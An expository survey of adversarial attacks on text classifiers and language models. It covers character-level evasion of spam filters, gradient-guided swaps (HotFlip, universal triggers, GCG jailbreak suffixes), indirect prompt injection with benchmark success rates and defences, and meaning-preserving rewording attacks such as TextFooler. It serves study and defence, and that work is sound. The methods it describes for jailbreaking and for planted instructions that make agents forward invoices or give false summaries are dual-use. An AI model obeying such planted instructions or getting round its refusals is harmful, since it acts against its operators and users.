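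Commercial spam filters still had this weakness five years after *Bad Characters*. For *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026) sent text messages to phones running three filtering apps, using a new SIM card so that the apps couldn't rely on the sender's reputation. They first checked which changes survived delivery. Invisible characters and lookalike letters arrived intact on Android and iPhone, but the sending app corrupted the control characters that reorderings need. The table gives the apps' accuracy on spam messages.

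| App | Unaltered | Space added inside words | Invisible characters | Lookalike letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mezo | 89.6% | 47.3% | 42.6% | 41.2% |
| SMS Shield | 78.5% | 51.4% | 45.2% | 42.7% |
| VeroSMS | 79.3% | 54.8% | 46.3% | 40.4% |

An ordinary space, which anyone can type and see, did almost as much damage as the hidden changes. Typos had a less consistent effect on the publicly available models that Salman and colleagues also tested. Inserting random letters raised the share of spam that one of these models caught from 78.3% to 89.0%, perhaps because garbled words are typical of spam.

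They also trained their own classifiers. The best caught 99.0% of unaltered spam and 94.1% of spam with added spaces, but only 41.3% of spam with lookalike letters. Adversarial training helped against changes similar to those in the training examples, but lookalike letters still reduced detection considerably. Their solution was to run several different models and flag a message if any model flagged it, which catches more altered spam but also blocks more legitimate messages.

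Large language models can cope with heavily corrupted text, though some do so much better than others. In *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) studied an adversary who is an examiner trying to stop students from pasting questions into a chatbot. They inserted an invisible character after every visible one in a set of school mathematics problems. DeepSeek-Reasoner's accuracy fell only from 94.4% to 88.5%, while a smaller model, Qwen3-30B, fell from 95.6% to 57.5%. With three invisible characters after each visible one, DeepSeek-Reasoner scored 70.6% and Qwen3-30B scored 2.2%.

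Most of the harm came from the inserted characters rather than the broken-up words, because a related model, Qwen3-32B, solved 93.0% of the problems when Zhuo and colleagues gave it clean text with every letter as its own token, compared with 95.6% normally. Telling Qwen3-30B to remove the inserted characters first raised its accuracy from 57.5% to 72.8%. Ordinary typos also do more harm when a task takes several steps. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) found that Qwen models' scores on a multilingual mathematics test fell from around 40 to around 27 under very heavy noise, whereas light noise hardly affected their scores on a simpler classification task.

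### Choosing swaps with the gradient

An adversary who knows the model's parameters can use them to choose which character or word to change, instead of guessing. HotFlip, which Ebrahimi and colleagues introduced, estimates the effect of every possible swap at once.

It starts by writing each token as a one-hot vector, a list with one entry for every token in the vocabulary, where the entry for the token actually present is 1 and the rest are 0. Replacing token *a* with token *b* lowers one entry from 1 to 0 and raises another from 0 to 1. Let *g*ᵢ(*b*) be the gradient of the loss with respect to the entry for *b* at position *i*. The estimated rise in the loss is then

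*g*ᵢ(*b*) − *g*ᵢ(*a*).

This is a first-order estimate, which means that it treats the loss as a straight line from the original text to the altered one.

Suppose a sentiment classifier gives each word a weight, adds the weights to get a score *z*, and computes the probability that a review is positive as *p* = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ). The review is "a warm and funny film". The weights are +0.8 for "warm", +0.9 for "funny", −0.1 for "film" and zero for the other two words. The score is 1.6, so *p* is about 83% and the loss is 0.184. The gradient entry for a word with weight *w* is −(1 − *p*)*w*, or about −0.168*w*. The estimated rise in loss from swapping one word for another is therefore 0.168 times the drop in weight.

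| Swap | Weights | Estimated rise in loss | Actual rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| film → movie | −0.1 → −0.2 | 0.017 | 0.018 |
| warm → mild | +0.8 → +0.1 | 0.118 | 0.157 |
| funny → goofy | +0.9 → −0.9 | 0.302 | 0.614 |

HotFlip chooses "goofy". The probability of "positive" falls to 45%, and the classifier labels the review negative. The estimated rise in loss was only half the actual rise, because the loss gets steeper as the classifier becomes less confident. This error doesn't matter here, since the adversary only needs the estimates to rank the swaps correctly. With a vocabulary of 20,000 words, this five-word review has nearly 100,000 possible single-word swaps. Trying each one would take a separate run of the model, while HotFlip needs only one run forward and one backward.

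In a deep network, the gradient can also rank candidate swaps in the wrong order, because replacing a token is a large jump and the gradient changes along the way. The best second swap also depends on the first. HotFlip therefore recomputes the gradient after each swap and uses beam search, which keeps several promising partial edits (ten in the experiments) instead of committing to one.

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested their attack, HotFlip, on a classifier that reads news stories letter by letter and sorts them into four topics. Changing one letter of "mood" in a story about Soweto's 100th birthday changed the classifier's answer from "World" (57% confidence) to "Science/Technology" (95%). HotFlip could change up to 10% of a story's characters but needed to change 4.18% on average. It fooled the classifier on more than 90% of stories, even when success required the classifier to have 90%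 confidence in the wrong topic. The changes barely affected people sorting the same stories, whose median accuracy fell from 87.49% to 85.71%.

Adversarial training on HotFlip's swaps reduced the attack's success rate from 98.16% to 69.32%. Training on random character changes reduced it only to 95.63%. Similarly, random noise did little to protect image classifiers.

Whole words were harder to swap. Ebrahimi and colleagues required each replacement to be close in meaning to the original and the same part of speech. Under these constraints, one or two swaps fooled a sentiment classifier on only 41 reviews, 2% of those it had labelled correctly. Synonym swaps are semantic-level attacks and need searches designed around meaning.

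### One string for every input

HotFlip has to run again for each new text. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for a short string that causes a chosen mistake when placed in front of any text. They started with a neutral filler such as "the the the", averaged the gradient over a batch of texts, swapped in tokens that, according to the gradient, would make the mistake more likely, and repeated. The adversary needs white-box access to some model during the search, but afterwards anyone can use the string without such access.

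Adding three unrelated words to the start of positive film reviews cut one classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. One word cut it to 46%, and ten words cut it to 13%. In another task, a model labels whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Adding "nobody" to the second sentence made one model label 99.43% of the sentences that did follow as contradictions. The same word cut another model's accuracy on those examples from 90.88% to 0.50%, even though that model had not been used to find the word. Wallace and colleagues traced this to the training data, in which certain words go with certain labels. Models that learn the same associations from the same data will tend to fail on the same trigger.

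*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used this approach for jailbreaks. Its method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), adds tokens after a request that a chatbot would refuse and adjusts them to raise the probability that the answer begins by agreeing, because a model that has begun to agree usually continues. GCG uses the gradient to make a shortlist of swaps at every position, runs the model on a random sample from the shortlist, and keeps the swap that makes the agreeing answer most probable. These runs make up for errors in the gradient's first-order estimate of each swap's effect.

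The choice of swaps to shortlist also affects the success rate. An earlier method, AutoPrompt, picks one position before comparing swaps. It produced the exact target text in 25% of cases on an open model, compared with 88% for GCG.

Zou and colleagues then searched for strings that worked on many requests and several small open models at once, and tried them on commercial chatbots. The strings succeeded up to 84% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 66% on Google's PaLM-2 and 2.1% on Claude. One of the open models, Vicuna, was trained on ChatGPT's answers, which may explain why the attack transferred so well to OpenAI's models. These rates were measured on 2023 chatbots and are weak evidence about current ones.

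*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) tested attacks on three kinds of model that score text. Retrievers find documents for a search query, rerankers sort them, and reward models grade a chatbot's answers during its training. An attack on a retriever or reranker succeeded if an edited, irrelevant passage ranked first, and an attack on a reward model succeeded if an edited bad answer scored higher than a good one. Each attack could take up to 512 steps, and the averages below count a failed attack as 512. "Trained models" here means models that were trained on a mixture of attacks.

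| Model | HotFlip success, untrained | Average steps | HotFlip success, trained | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever | 100% | 16 | 100% | 24 |
| Reranker | 97.9% | 62 | 94.5% | 151 |
| Reward model | 95.3% | 94 | 64.7% | 272 |

For retrievers and rerankers, training slowed attacks but prevented few of them. Tamber and colleagues set a generous limit of 512 steps because smaller limits can make a model appear much more robust than it is.

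Attacks that used a second language model to suggest plausible replacements needed neither the gradient nor access to the target's parameters. They succeeded against the untrained reward model 99.3% of the time, in about half as many steps as HotFlip.

Training against swaps gave little protection against added text. Inserting an unrelated sentence into a relevant passage should never raise its score, but it did 21.1% of the time with the untrained reranker and 23.0% of the time with one trained on typos and similar edits. Training on inserted sentences reduced this to 0.20%, but also made the reranker slightly easier to attack with HotFlip, which needed 52 steps instead of 62.

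### Planted instructions

Prompt injection places instructions in a language model's input so that the model follows them against the wishes of its operator or user. In direct prompt injection, the person typing to the model writes the instruction. For example, a customer might tell a shop's chatbot to ignore the shop's limit on discounts. In indirect prompt injection, the adversary puts the instruction in a web page, email or file and waits for someone else's model to read it.

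Jailbreaks differ from planted instructions because they try to make the model do what its developer trained it to refuse. An instruction hidden in an email, by contrast, might tell an assistant to forward an invoice to a new address. Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't stop this, because forwarding invoices is ordinary work. A user who adds a GCG string to their own forbidden request is jailbreaking the model, but nobody has planted an instruction against that user's wishes. The two attacks occur together when a planted instruction asks for something the model would normally refuse.

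Prompt injection is possible because a language model receives everything as one sequence. The operator's rules, the user's request and the retrieved document all become tokens, one after another, and the model computes

*p*(next token | rules, request, document).

Nothing in this calculation forces the model to treat the document only as information. Developers put markers between the parts and train the model to give the operator's text priority. But the markers are tokens too, and the priority is a learned tendency that can fail on unusual inputs, just as a classifier can. A conventional database program can avoid this problem by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never runs the data as a command, but ordinary language models have no such separation.

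*Not what you've signed up for* (2023) described indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it on applications including Microsoft's Bing Chat. It argued that once a model retrieves outside text and can call other programs, an adversary can affect users remotely. The risk has grown with the use of agents, models that carry out tasks by browsing, running code or sending messages. An agent can also pass a planted instruction to another model through its output.

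The instruction doesn't have to be visible to the user. Graves hid short instructions in invisible characters inside trivia questions and checked whether five models gave the hidden answer or the correct one. Without tools or a hint about the hidden text, the models followed the instruction at most 1.1% of the time. With a tool for running code but no hint, they followed it 0–11% of the time. With both the tool and an explanation of the encoding, the most susceptible models followed it 98–100% of the time. An attacker who controls only a web page usually can't add that explanation to the operator's prompt, so the low rates are the better guide to the present risk from web pages. The results also suggest that access to tools can make a harmless string dangerous.

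### How often planted instructions succeed

Published success rates vary widely, partly because the tests count different things. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 participants made more than 271,000 attempts against 13 models. About 3% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded, and the rate for individual models ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%. Participants could see the whole conversation, which helped them, but an attempt counted as a success only if the agent carried out a harmful action and also met conditions for concealing it.

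*INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark from October, found that an average of 19.6% of attacked runs were compromised as judged by a language model, and 15.4% according to fixed checks. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), the attack success rate on a set of legal tasks ranged from 9.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 66.2% for GPT-5.2. The rate for OSS-120B, an open model, was lower than GPT-5.2's, at 30.9%, only because it often lost track of the text and missed the planted instruction, so a low rate can be a sign of a weak model.

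The setting can matter as much as the model. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported on Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without additional safeguards. After 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, the success rate would reach 86% after only ten attempts, so some of the test cases must have been much harder to attack than others. The single-attempt figure still understates the risk from an adversary who can send many emails at no cost.

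Newer models have improved on some tests. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a prompt injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. In the competition, a model's family and training method mattered more than its general capability, so developers can't count on more capable models being safer.

### Filters, training and permissions

A filter examines incoming text and blocks anything that resembles a planted instruction. The filter is usually a classifier itself, so it can miss instructions with unfamiliar wording or altered characters. It also has to let through legitimate instructions, such as those in recipes, manuals and emails that ask for a reply.

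Developers can instead train the model to ignore instructions in retrieved text, or give it a narrow task so that it is less likely to follow other instructions. These measures make attacks succeed less often but don't guarantee that any particular attack will fail. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that adaptive attacks get past many published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection.

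System design can limit the damage when a planted instruction succeeds. An assistant that can read email but not send it cannot forward an invoice, even if an email tells it to. If the assistant needs to send messages, the surrounding software can restrict the recipients or ask the user to approve each message. These rules are enforced outside the model, so an adversary can't remove them by manipulating the model. However, they make the assistant less useful, and people who see many approval requests may stop reading them.

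Planted instructions can corrupt an agent's ordinary work even when its actions are restricted. An assistant that can't send anything can still give its user a false summary of an email. In *INFUSE*, planted instructions reduced GPT-4o-mini's score on its assigned tasks from 77.5% to 62.6%.

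## What it means for a change to preserve meaning

A fraud filter that passes a reworded message has made a mistake only if the message is still fraudulent. Attacks on pixels and characters rarely change the correct answer, because a change that nobody notices seldom alters what a picture shows or what a text says. An adversary who rewrites a whole message may change every word, so a definition of semantic-level attacks has to require that the correct answer stay the same.

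Let *x* be the original input, *x*′ the altered one, *f* the model and *O* a reference judge who gives the correct answer to any input. The attack succeeds if

*O*(*x*′) = *O*(*x*) = *f*(*x*) and *f*(*x*′) ≠ *f*(*x*).

In a meaning-preserving attack, the original input *x* and the changed input *x*′ have the same correct answer, but the model gets *x* right and *x*′ wrong. The definition doesn't limit how different *x* and *x*′ may look. In practice, a group of people usually votes on whether the correct answer has stayed the same.

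When the judge can answer only "fraud" or "legitimate", two fraudulent messages about completely different things would meet the condition. A stricter definition also compares the content. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio, 2026) treats two questions as semantically equivalent if each entails the other and both have the same correct answer. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "The dog barked all night" entails "An animal made a noise", but the reverse doesn't hold, so the two are not equivalent.

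Most attacks on images replace the judge with a limit on distance, ‖*x*′ − *x*‖ ≤ ε, because researchers assume that a small enough change doesn't change the correct answer. But distance is a poor guide to whether two images mean the same thing. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) point out in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that moving a picture one pixel sideways makes almost no difference to a person, yet is a large change by the usual measures. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) replaced the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, and random noise of the same L2 size was imperceptible when they added it to the original photograph.

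### Small changes that alter the right answer

A model can also fail by keeping its answer when the right answer has changed. Tramèr and colleagues call inputs that cause this failure invariance adversarial examples, and studied them using handwritten digits. For each of 100 test digits, their program searched for a similar image of a different digit, trying small rotations, shifts and changes of size. It then altered the test digit to resemble that image, up to a set limit. Changing 20 of the 784 pixels in one image turned a 3 into a 5. Forty people labelled the results, and an attack counted as a success if at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit.

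| Change | Share of digits that people relabelled |
|---|---|
| A few pixels (about 26 on average when successful) | 55% |
| Every pixel by up to 0.3 | 21% |
| Every pixel by up to 0.4 | 37% |
| Every pixel by up to 0.4, edited by hand | 88% |

One hardened model was mathematically proven to classify at least 87% of test digits correctly under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the 100 automated examples at that limit, its answers matched the original labels 96% of the time but people's labels only 63%. On the 50 handmade examples, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it concerns the original labels, so it guarantees that the model will often still answer "3" after a change has turned the digit into a 5.

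Hardening networks against attack made them worse at classifying images whose meaning had changed. On digits that people labelled differently after a few pixels were changed, an ordinary network matched the new label 80% of the time, while five hardened networks matched it between 27% and 58% of the time.

The size of a change to an image doesn't determine whether the change preserves the image's meaning. For every image, there is some smallest change that alters the right answer. If the developer trains the model to resist only changes smaller than that, larger changes that preserve meaning can still fool it. Training it to resist all changes up to some larger size teaches it to ignore at least one change that alters the right answer.

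A measure of distance would avoid the dilemma if it put every image with the same correct label as *x* closer to *x* than any image with a different label. Tramèr and colleagues proved that constructing such a measure is as hard as solving the classification task. A developer who had one would need only a single labelled example of each class, and could give every new image the label of the nearest example. A distance formula can therefore replace the judge only if it already encodes the judge's knowledge of the correct labels.

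Tramèr and colleagues chose digits, a simple case, because no other image task had strongly hardened models. Bartoldson and colleagues later estimated that about one attacked photograph in ten no longer fits its label, which suggests that the problem also affects colour photographs.

### What the adversary has to preserve

Some adversaries don't need to preserve the meaning of an existing input. Gilmer and colleagues describe five sets of rules, which differ in what the adversary may submit.

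| Rule set | What the adversary may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input, with changes that no person can detect | No compelling one found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input, with any changes that keep its content | A pirated stream of a boxing match |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that seems genuine to a person | A harmless-sounding advertisement that gives a voice assistant a command |
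| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries the required content or function | Spam or malware |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | A fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

In the boxing example, a pirate streams a pay-per-view match to people who haven't paid, while an automated system looks for streams that match the copyrighted one. The pirate can crop the picture, add a large border or film a television screen. Viewers notice these changes but don't mind them as long as they can follow the fight. They want the pirate to succeed, so the pirate gains nothing by hiding the changes from them.

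Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service where the adversary would have to make an undetectable change, and found no convincing case. A subtle change often helps the adversary, for example by delaying discovery, but if it fails, the adversary can usually try an obvious one.

Semantic-level attacks cover both the content-preserving rule, under which the adversary has to start from a particular input, and the content-constrained rule, under which they don't. The pirate has to start from a particular match because that is the one viewers want to see. The fraudster who writes to the bank's customers can use any message that persuades them to move their savings. A test that only counts successful rewordings of a fixed set of messages will underestimate the fraudster, who can write a new one from scratch.

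### Why a changed answer points to a fault

The case for treating a successful rewording as evidence against the model runs as follows:

1. The altered input means the same as the original.
2. The right answer depends only on the meaning.
3. The model gave the two inputs different answers.
4. Therefore, at least one of the model's answers was wrong.

The argument is valid, and a tester can use it without knowing the right answer. *Reasoning Capabilities and Invariability of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test that asks models the same questions with small changes in context and terminology, and counts how often the answers change, whether or not they are correct. Another batch negates the questions, so the right answers flip. Accuracy alone could miss inconsistent answers, because a model might get half the questions right in every version but a different half each time.

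Step 3 needs more care when the model writes free text, because two differently worded answers can both be right. Sharma and colleagues studied models that answer questions from a supplied document. They counted an attack as successful only if the model's answer to the original question was faithful to the document and its answer to the reworded question was not.

The two premises are harder to establish than the logic. Both can fail in ways that make a sound model look faulty.

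### Whether the meaning survived

In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) tested whether two attacks, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, preserve meaning. Both attacks replace words with supposed synonyms until a classifier changes its answer. Ten people rated each text on whether the changes preserved its meaning, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). The researchers set the pass mark at 4 ("agree"). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70.

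Some of TextFooler's swaps changed the meaning of the text, which helps explain the low ratings. In one film review, it changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier's answer went from positive to negative, which seems reasonable. In another review, "hardly memorable" became "just memorable", and the answer went from negative to positive. That swap removed a negation, so the classifier may well have been right both times.

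*Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), which introduced TextFooler, had reported more reassuring results. When people labelled the original and altered texts, their labels agreed for 92% of film reviews and 85% of sentence pairs. The two findings are compatible, because a review's meaning can change while the review stays negative. If people confirm that the right label is unchanged, the argument no longer needs its first two premises, and a changed answer from the model is an error. But an unchanged label is little evidence that the text still conveys the adversary's message, which is what a spammer cares about.

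Swapping a word for its synonym can change a text's correct label. *Double Perturbation* (2021) asked people to judge the sentiment of texts before and after such a swap. Their judgment stayed the same for 85% of the original texts but for only 71% of those the paper had identified as vulnerable. If every vulnerable text were counted as a successful attack, more than a quarter of the successes would be doubtful.

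The problem is worse for fact-checking, where changing one word can turn a false claim into a true one. Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025) reported in *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* that their attack fooled a hardened fact-checking model on every text. An automatic measure gave the altered texts an average similarity to the originals of 0.84 out of 1. Human judges rated a sample made up almost entirely of attacks on that model and found that 7% kept the original meaning, 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense. The attack took its replacements from a language model that predicts which words fit a gap, and an antonym often fits as well as a synonym.

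Rewriting by a large language model produces more fluent text but can still change its meaning. Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *From Insight to Exploit*, used language models to rewrite spam, hateful posts and false news until another model misclassified them. In one example, the false claim that a congressman was "responsible for" a federal loan guarantee became the claim that he had "supported" it. The second claim is weaker and could be true, so a model that labels the first false and the second true has not necessarily contradicted itself.

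### When wording is part of the answer

The second premise fails when the right answer depends on how something is said. Morris and colleagues give the example of a classifier that sorts passages into Modern and Early Modern English. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but can change the correct label. The correct label can also change in authorship classification, since a faithful paraphrase by someone else may no longer be the original author's writing.

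Tone causes trouble more often, because moderation systems often judge it. Sultana and colleagues' main attack got 96.8% of its hateful posts past GPT-4o, but they noticed that the rewritten posts were less aggressive. In one post that rated someone on a ten-point scale, the rewrite replaced an insult with "this person". A moderator could reasonably decide that the new version is rude but not hateful. In that case the classifier made no mistake, and the success rate partly measures how well the attack removed the hatred.

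Irony makes it hard to say what a change must preserve. "Lovely, they cancelled my train again" is a complaint in cheerful words. Rewording it as "I am pleased that they cancelled my train again" keeps the literal sense but may lose the complaint. A sentiment classifier could correctly label the first negative and the second positive, so whoever judges whether the meaning was preserved needs to know what the writer meant as well as the literal sense.

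Translation changes almost every word while keeping most of the meaning. A fraudulent request to move savings to a new account is still fraudulent in French, so a filter that blocks only the English version has a weakness. But a writer usually has to choose between a formal and an informal "you" in French, and not in English, so a classifier that grades politeness could correctly give the two versions different scores. Whether a translation counts as the same input therefore depends on the task.

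People disagree even when the task is clear. Two annotators checked 150 examples for Sharma and colleagues, and agreed on whether questions were equivalent with a Cohen's kappa of 0.634, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. If each annotator called half the pairs equivalent, they would have agreed on about 82% of pairs. They agreed more about whether a model's answer was faithful to its document, with a kappa of 0.792. In Morris and colleagues' ratings, only about five of the ten judges chose the most common rating for a typical text.

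The reference judge *O* in the definition is therefore a simplification. Published results should include how many people judged each text and how many had to agree, as Tramèr and colleagues did with their 70% rule. If the judges are evenly split, the model's answer is weak evidence of a fault.

### Measuring sameness of meaning

An attack may try thousands of candidate texts, far too many for people to read. Most attacks therefore use an encoder, a model that turns a whole sentence into a list of numbers, and compare the lists *u* and *v* for the original and altered sentences by their cosine similarity:

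cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖).

The cosine similarity between the encoder's lists of numbers for the original and the candidate is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The attack rejects any candidate whose similarity is below a chosen threshold. As *SPARTA* (2025) notes, the threshold depends on the encoder, so a similarity of 0.9 in one study may be stricter or looser than 0.9 in another.

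Encoders give high similarity scores to sentences that share a topic and many words, even if they say opposite things. Sultana and colleagues compared a sentence calling a project a complete success that exceeded expectations with one calling it a complete failure that fell short of them. The pair had a cosine similarity of 0.819 and scored 0.964 out of 1 on BERTScore, another automatic measure. *destroR* (2025), which tests attacks on Bangla text, acknowledges that its encoder can overestimate similarity for very short passages and that no human raters have checked its results.

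Sultana and colleagues used a language model as the judge instead, and GPT-4o rated the similarity of the success and failure sentences at 1 out of 10. They also argue that cosine similarity is too strict, because a spam message and a rewrite that they considered effective scored only 0.287. That low score seems right, though, because the original told the reader to ring a number about a customer service announcement, while the rewrite mentioned changes to billing and a monthly subscription. Only the phone number and the request to ring it stayed the same. The rewrite still serves the spammer's purpose, so it meets Gilmer and colleagues' content-constrained rule, but it doesn't preserve the meaning of the original.

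Language models can also overestimate similarity. Llama-3-70B gave high similarity scores to rewritten spam that kept only fragments of the original. Some researchers combine methods, as in *LBA* (2026), which reports cosine similarity and uses GPT-4o to check whether each altered text still fits its correct label.

An entailment check tests whether each text follows from the other, which should catch both a lost negation and an added claim. Sharma and colleagues used a language model for this, but only on the finished attacks, because checking every candidate would have taken too much computation. During the search they used cosine similarity instead, with thresholds from 0.75 to 0.99. They attacked two small models with a version of GCG that replaces words in the question. The attack succeeded 80–100% of the time before the entailment check and 0–20% after it. These figures appear to rest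 on only about 12 to 15 questions per setting, so small differences between thresholds mean little, but the drop is far too large to be due to chance.

The check that a rewording preserves meaning is sometimes wrong. Sharma and colleagues list among their successful attacks a question that asked for the initial suspected cause of an earthquake and was reworded to ask for the leading theory. According to the document, officials first suspected one fault and days later named another, so the two questions could have different answers.

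Human ratings remain the reference for all these measures, but they depend on the question asked. People tend to call two sentences "similar" if they share most of their words, even when the meanings differ, so Morris and colleagues asked explicitly whether the changes preserved the meaning. *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020) describes a useful control, in which people also rated pairs of identical texts. Without this baseline, a reader can't tell how much of a low rating comes from the attack and how much from careless or cautious raters. Automatic and human judgments sometimes match, as *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification* (2021) reported for its own attacks.

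### How the threshold changes the result

Suppose *s*(*x*, *x*′) is the similarity between the original and altered texts, and τ is the threshold. The reported success rate is then

the share of texts with *f*(*x*′) ≠ *f*(*x*) and *s*(*x*, *x*′) ≥ τ.

For a fixed set of altered texts, raising the similarity threshold τ can only lower the attack success rate. Morris and colleagues measured the size of this effect by setting thresholds to match human judgment. They raised the minimum cosine similarity between swapped words from TextFooler's 0.5 to 0.9, required at least 0.98 between whole passages, and added a grammar check.

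| Texts | Meaning rating before | After | Attack success before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Business reviews | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Sentences from film reviews | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |

The attack's success rate fell from about 95% to 7.2% on one collection of sentence pairs and 14.8% on another. The stricter rule for words caused most of the drop. Removing that rule raised the success rate on the film review sentences from 10.6% to 52.9%, whereas removing the grammar check raised it only to 11.6%.

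These results suggest that most of TextFooler's original successes depended on changes that people wouldn't accept. But requiring a similarity of 0.98 allows little more than a few careful swaps, and it probably excludes many faithful paraphrases along with the bad ones. Morris and colleagues so left open how the classifiers would cope with paraphrases that do preserve meaning.

Some studies also put a threshold on the model's output. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) tests altered images on models that describe pictures, and compares the description of each altered image with that of the image the adversary wants the model to describe instead. It counts an attack as successful if the similarity exceeds 0.5, and also reports success rates for thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9, so readers can check whether one attack beats another at every threshold or only at 0.5.

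Comparing success rates can misidentify the better search method when attacks set different limits on changes in meaning. TextFooler had reported higher success rates than GeneticAttack, but it accepted word swaps with a similarity of 0.5, while GeneticAttack required 0.75. When Morris and colleagues applied the same strict limits to both, GeneticAttack's search succeeded on 12.0% of the film review sentences and TextFooler's on 10.6%, although GeneticAttack needed about 160 times as many queries.

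## Semantic-level attacks: rewording text, rewriting code, altering scenes

If a bank's filter blocks a fraudster's message, the fraudster can reword it and try again. Attack programs automate this by repeatedly proposing a rewrite, checking that it still means the same, sending it to the model, and using the result to choose the next rewrite. The same method works for code and images, with different ways of proposing and checking changes.

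Bethany, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines*, wrote the loop's goal as four conditions. A rewrite *x*′ of a text *x* with correct label *y* succeeds only if

*S*(*x*, *x*′) ≥ τ, *Sem*(*x*, *x*′) = 1, *Coh*(*x*′) = 1 and *f*(*x*′) ≠ *y*.

*S* is a similarity score with threshold τ, *Sem* is a yes-or-no check that the main claim hasn't changed, and *Coh* checks that the text is grammatical and readable. The adversary can test all three on their own computer, but must query the target to test the remaining condition. The target's operator can limit queries or charge for them.

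### Swapping words one at a time

TextFooler, the synonym-swapping attack from *Is BERT Really Robust?*, needs the target's confidence scores but none of its internals. It begins by finding the words that matter most. It deletes each word *w* in turn and measures how far the target's confidence in the current label *y* falls:

*I*(*w*) = *F*ᵧ(*x*) − *F*ᵧ(*x* without *w*).

If deleting a word changes the predicted label, TextFooler also adds the rise in confidence in the new label to that word's score, which moves the word up the ranking.

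Suppose the bank's filter gives the message "Your account is in danger: transfer your savings today" a 92% probability of being fraud (an invented figure).

| Deleted word | Confidence in "fraud" | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| danger | 0.61 | 0.31 |
| transfer | 0.70 | 0.22 |
| savings | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| account | 0.86 | 0.06 |
| today | 0.89 | 0.03 |

TextFooler skips very common words such as "your" and "in", so it starts with "danger". It looks up the 50 nearest words in a set of word vectors designed for finding synonyms. It drops "dangerous", which is a different part of speech, and any word that makes the sentence too different from the original, as measured by an encoder. Suppose "risk", "peril" and "jeopardy" remain, and give confidences of 0.84, 0.71 and 0.66. None of them changes the model's answer, so TextFooler keeps "jeopardy", which gives the lowest confidence, and moves on to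 "transfer".

Once "jeopardy" is in place, the filter's confidence in its original label is 0.57 with "move", 0.44 with "shift" and 0.38 with "relocate". Both "shift" and "relocate" change the label to "legitimate". TextFooler picks the one that keeps the sentence closer to the original, say "shift", even though "relocate" lowers the confidence further. The customer receives "Your account is in jeopardy: shift your savings today."

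This took 16 queries: one for the original, nine for the deletions and six for the candidates. Longer texts take far more. Against BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, TextFooler reduced accuracy on film review sentences from 86.0% to 11.5%, using an average of 166 queries per sentence. On news articles averaging 885 words, it reduced accuracy from 97.8% to 19.3% but needed an average of 4,403 queries per article. Morris and colleagues found that many of its swaps also change the meaning.

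A query limit therefore defends well against this method. When Na, Choi and Lee (2025) limited TextFooler to ten queries per text in *Q-FAKER*, it failed on every text in two spam datasets and two datasets of sensitive information. In the bank example, ten queries would cover only the original and the deletions.

Na and colleagues need no queries because they attack a substitute model. Their program keeps the first half of a text and has a small language model write the rest, using the substitute's gradients to steer it towards a wrong label. It succeeded on 54.6% of texts in one of the sensitive information datasets, but on only 5.1% and 0.7% in the two spam datasets. It is doubtful that a text keeps its meaning when half of it is replaced, and a spam message could easily lose the link or phone number it was meant to deliver.

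### Rewriting whole sentences

Swapping words leaves a sentence's structure unchanged. A paraphrase network is a neural network trained on pairs of sentences with the same meaning to reword whole sentences. Some, including Iyyer and colleagues' 2018 network, also take a sentence structure as input. The adversary can use these to rephrase the warning as a question or put the condition first, then query the target with each version. Paraphrasing also removes some watermarks from generated text.

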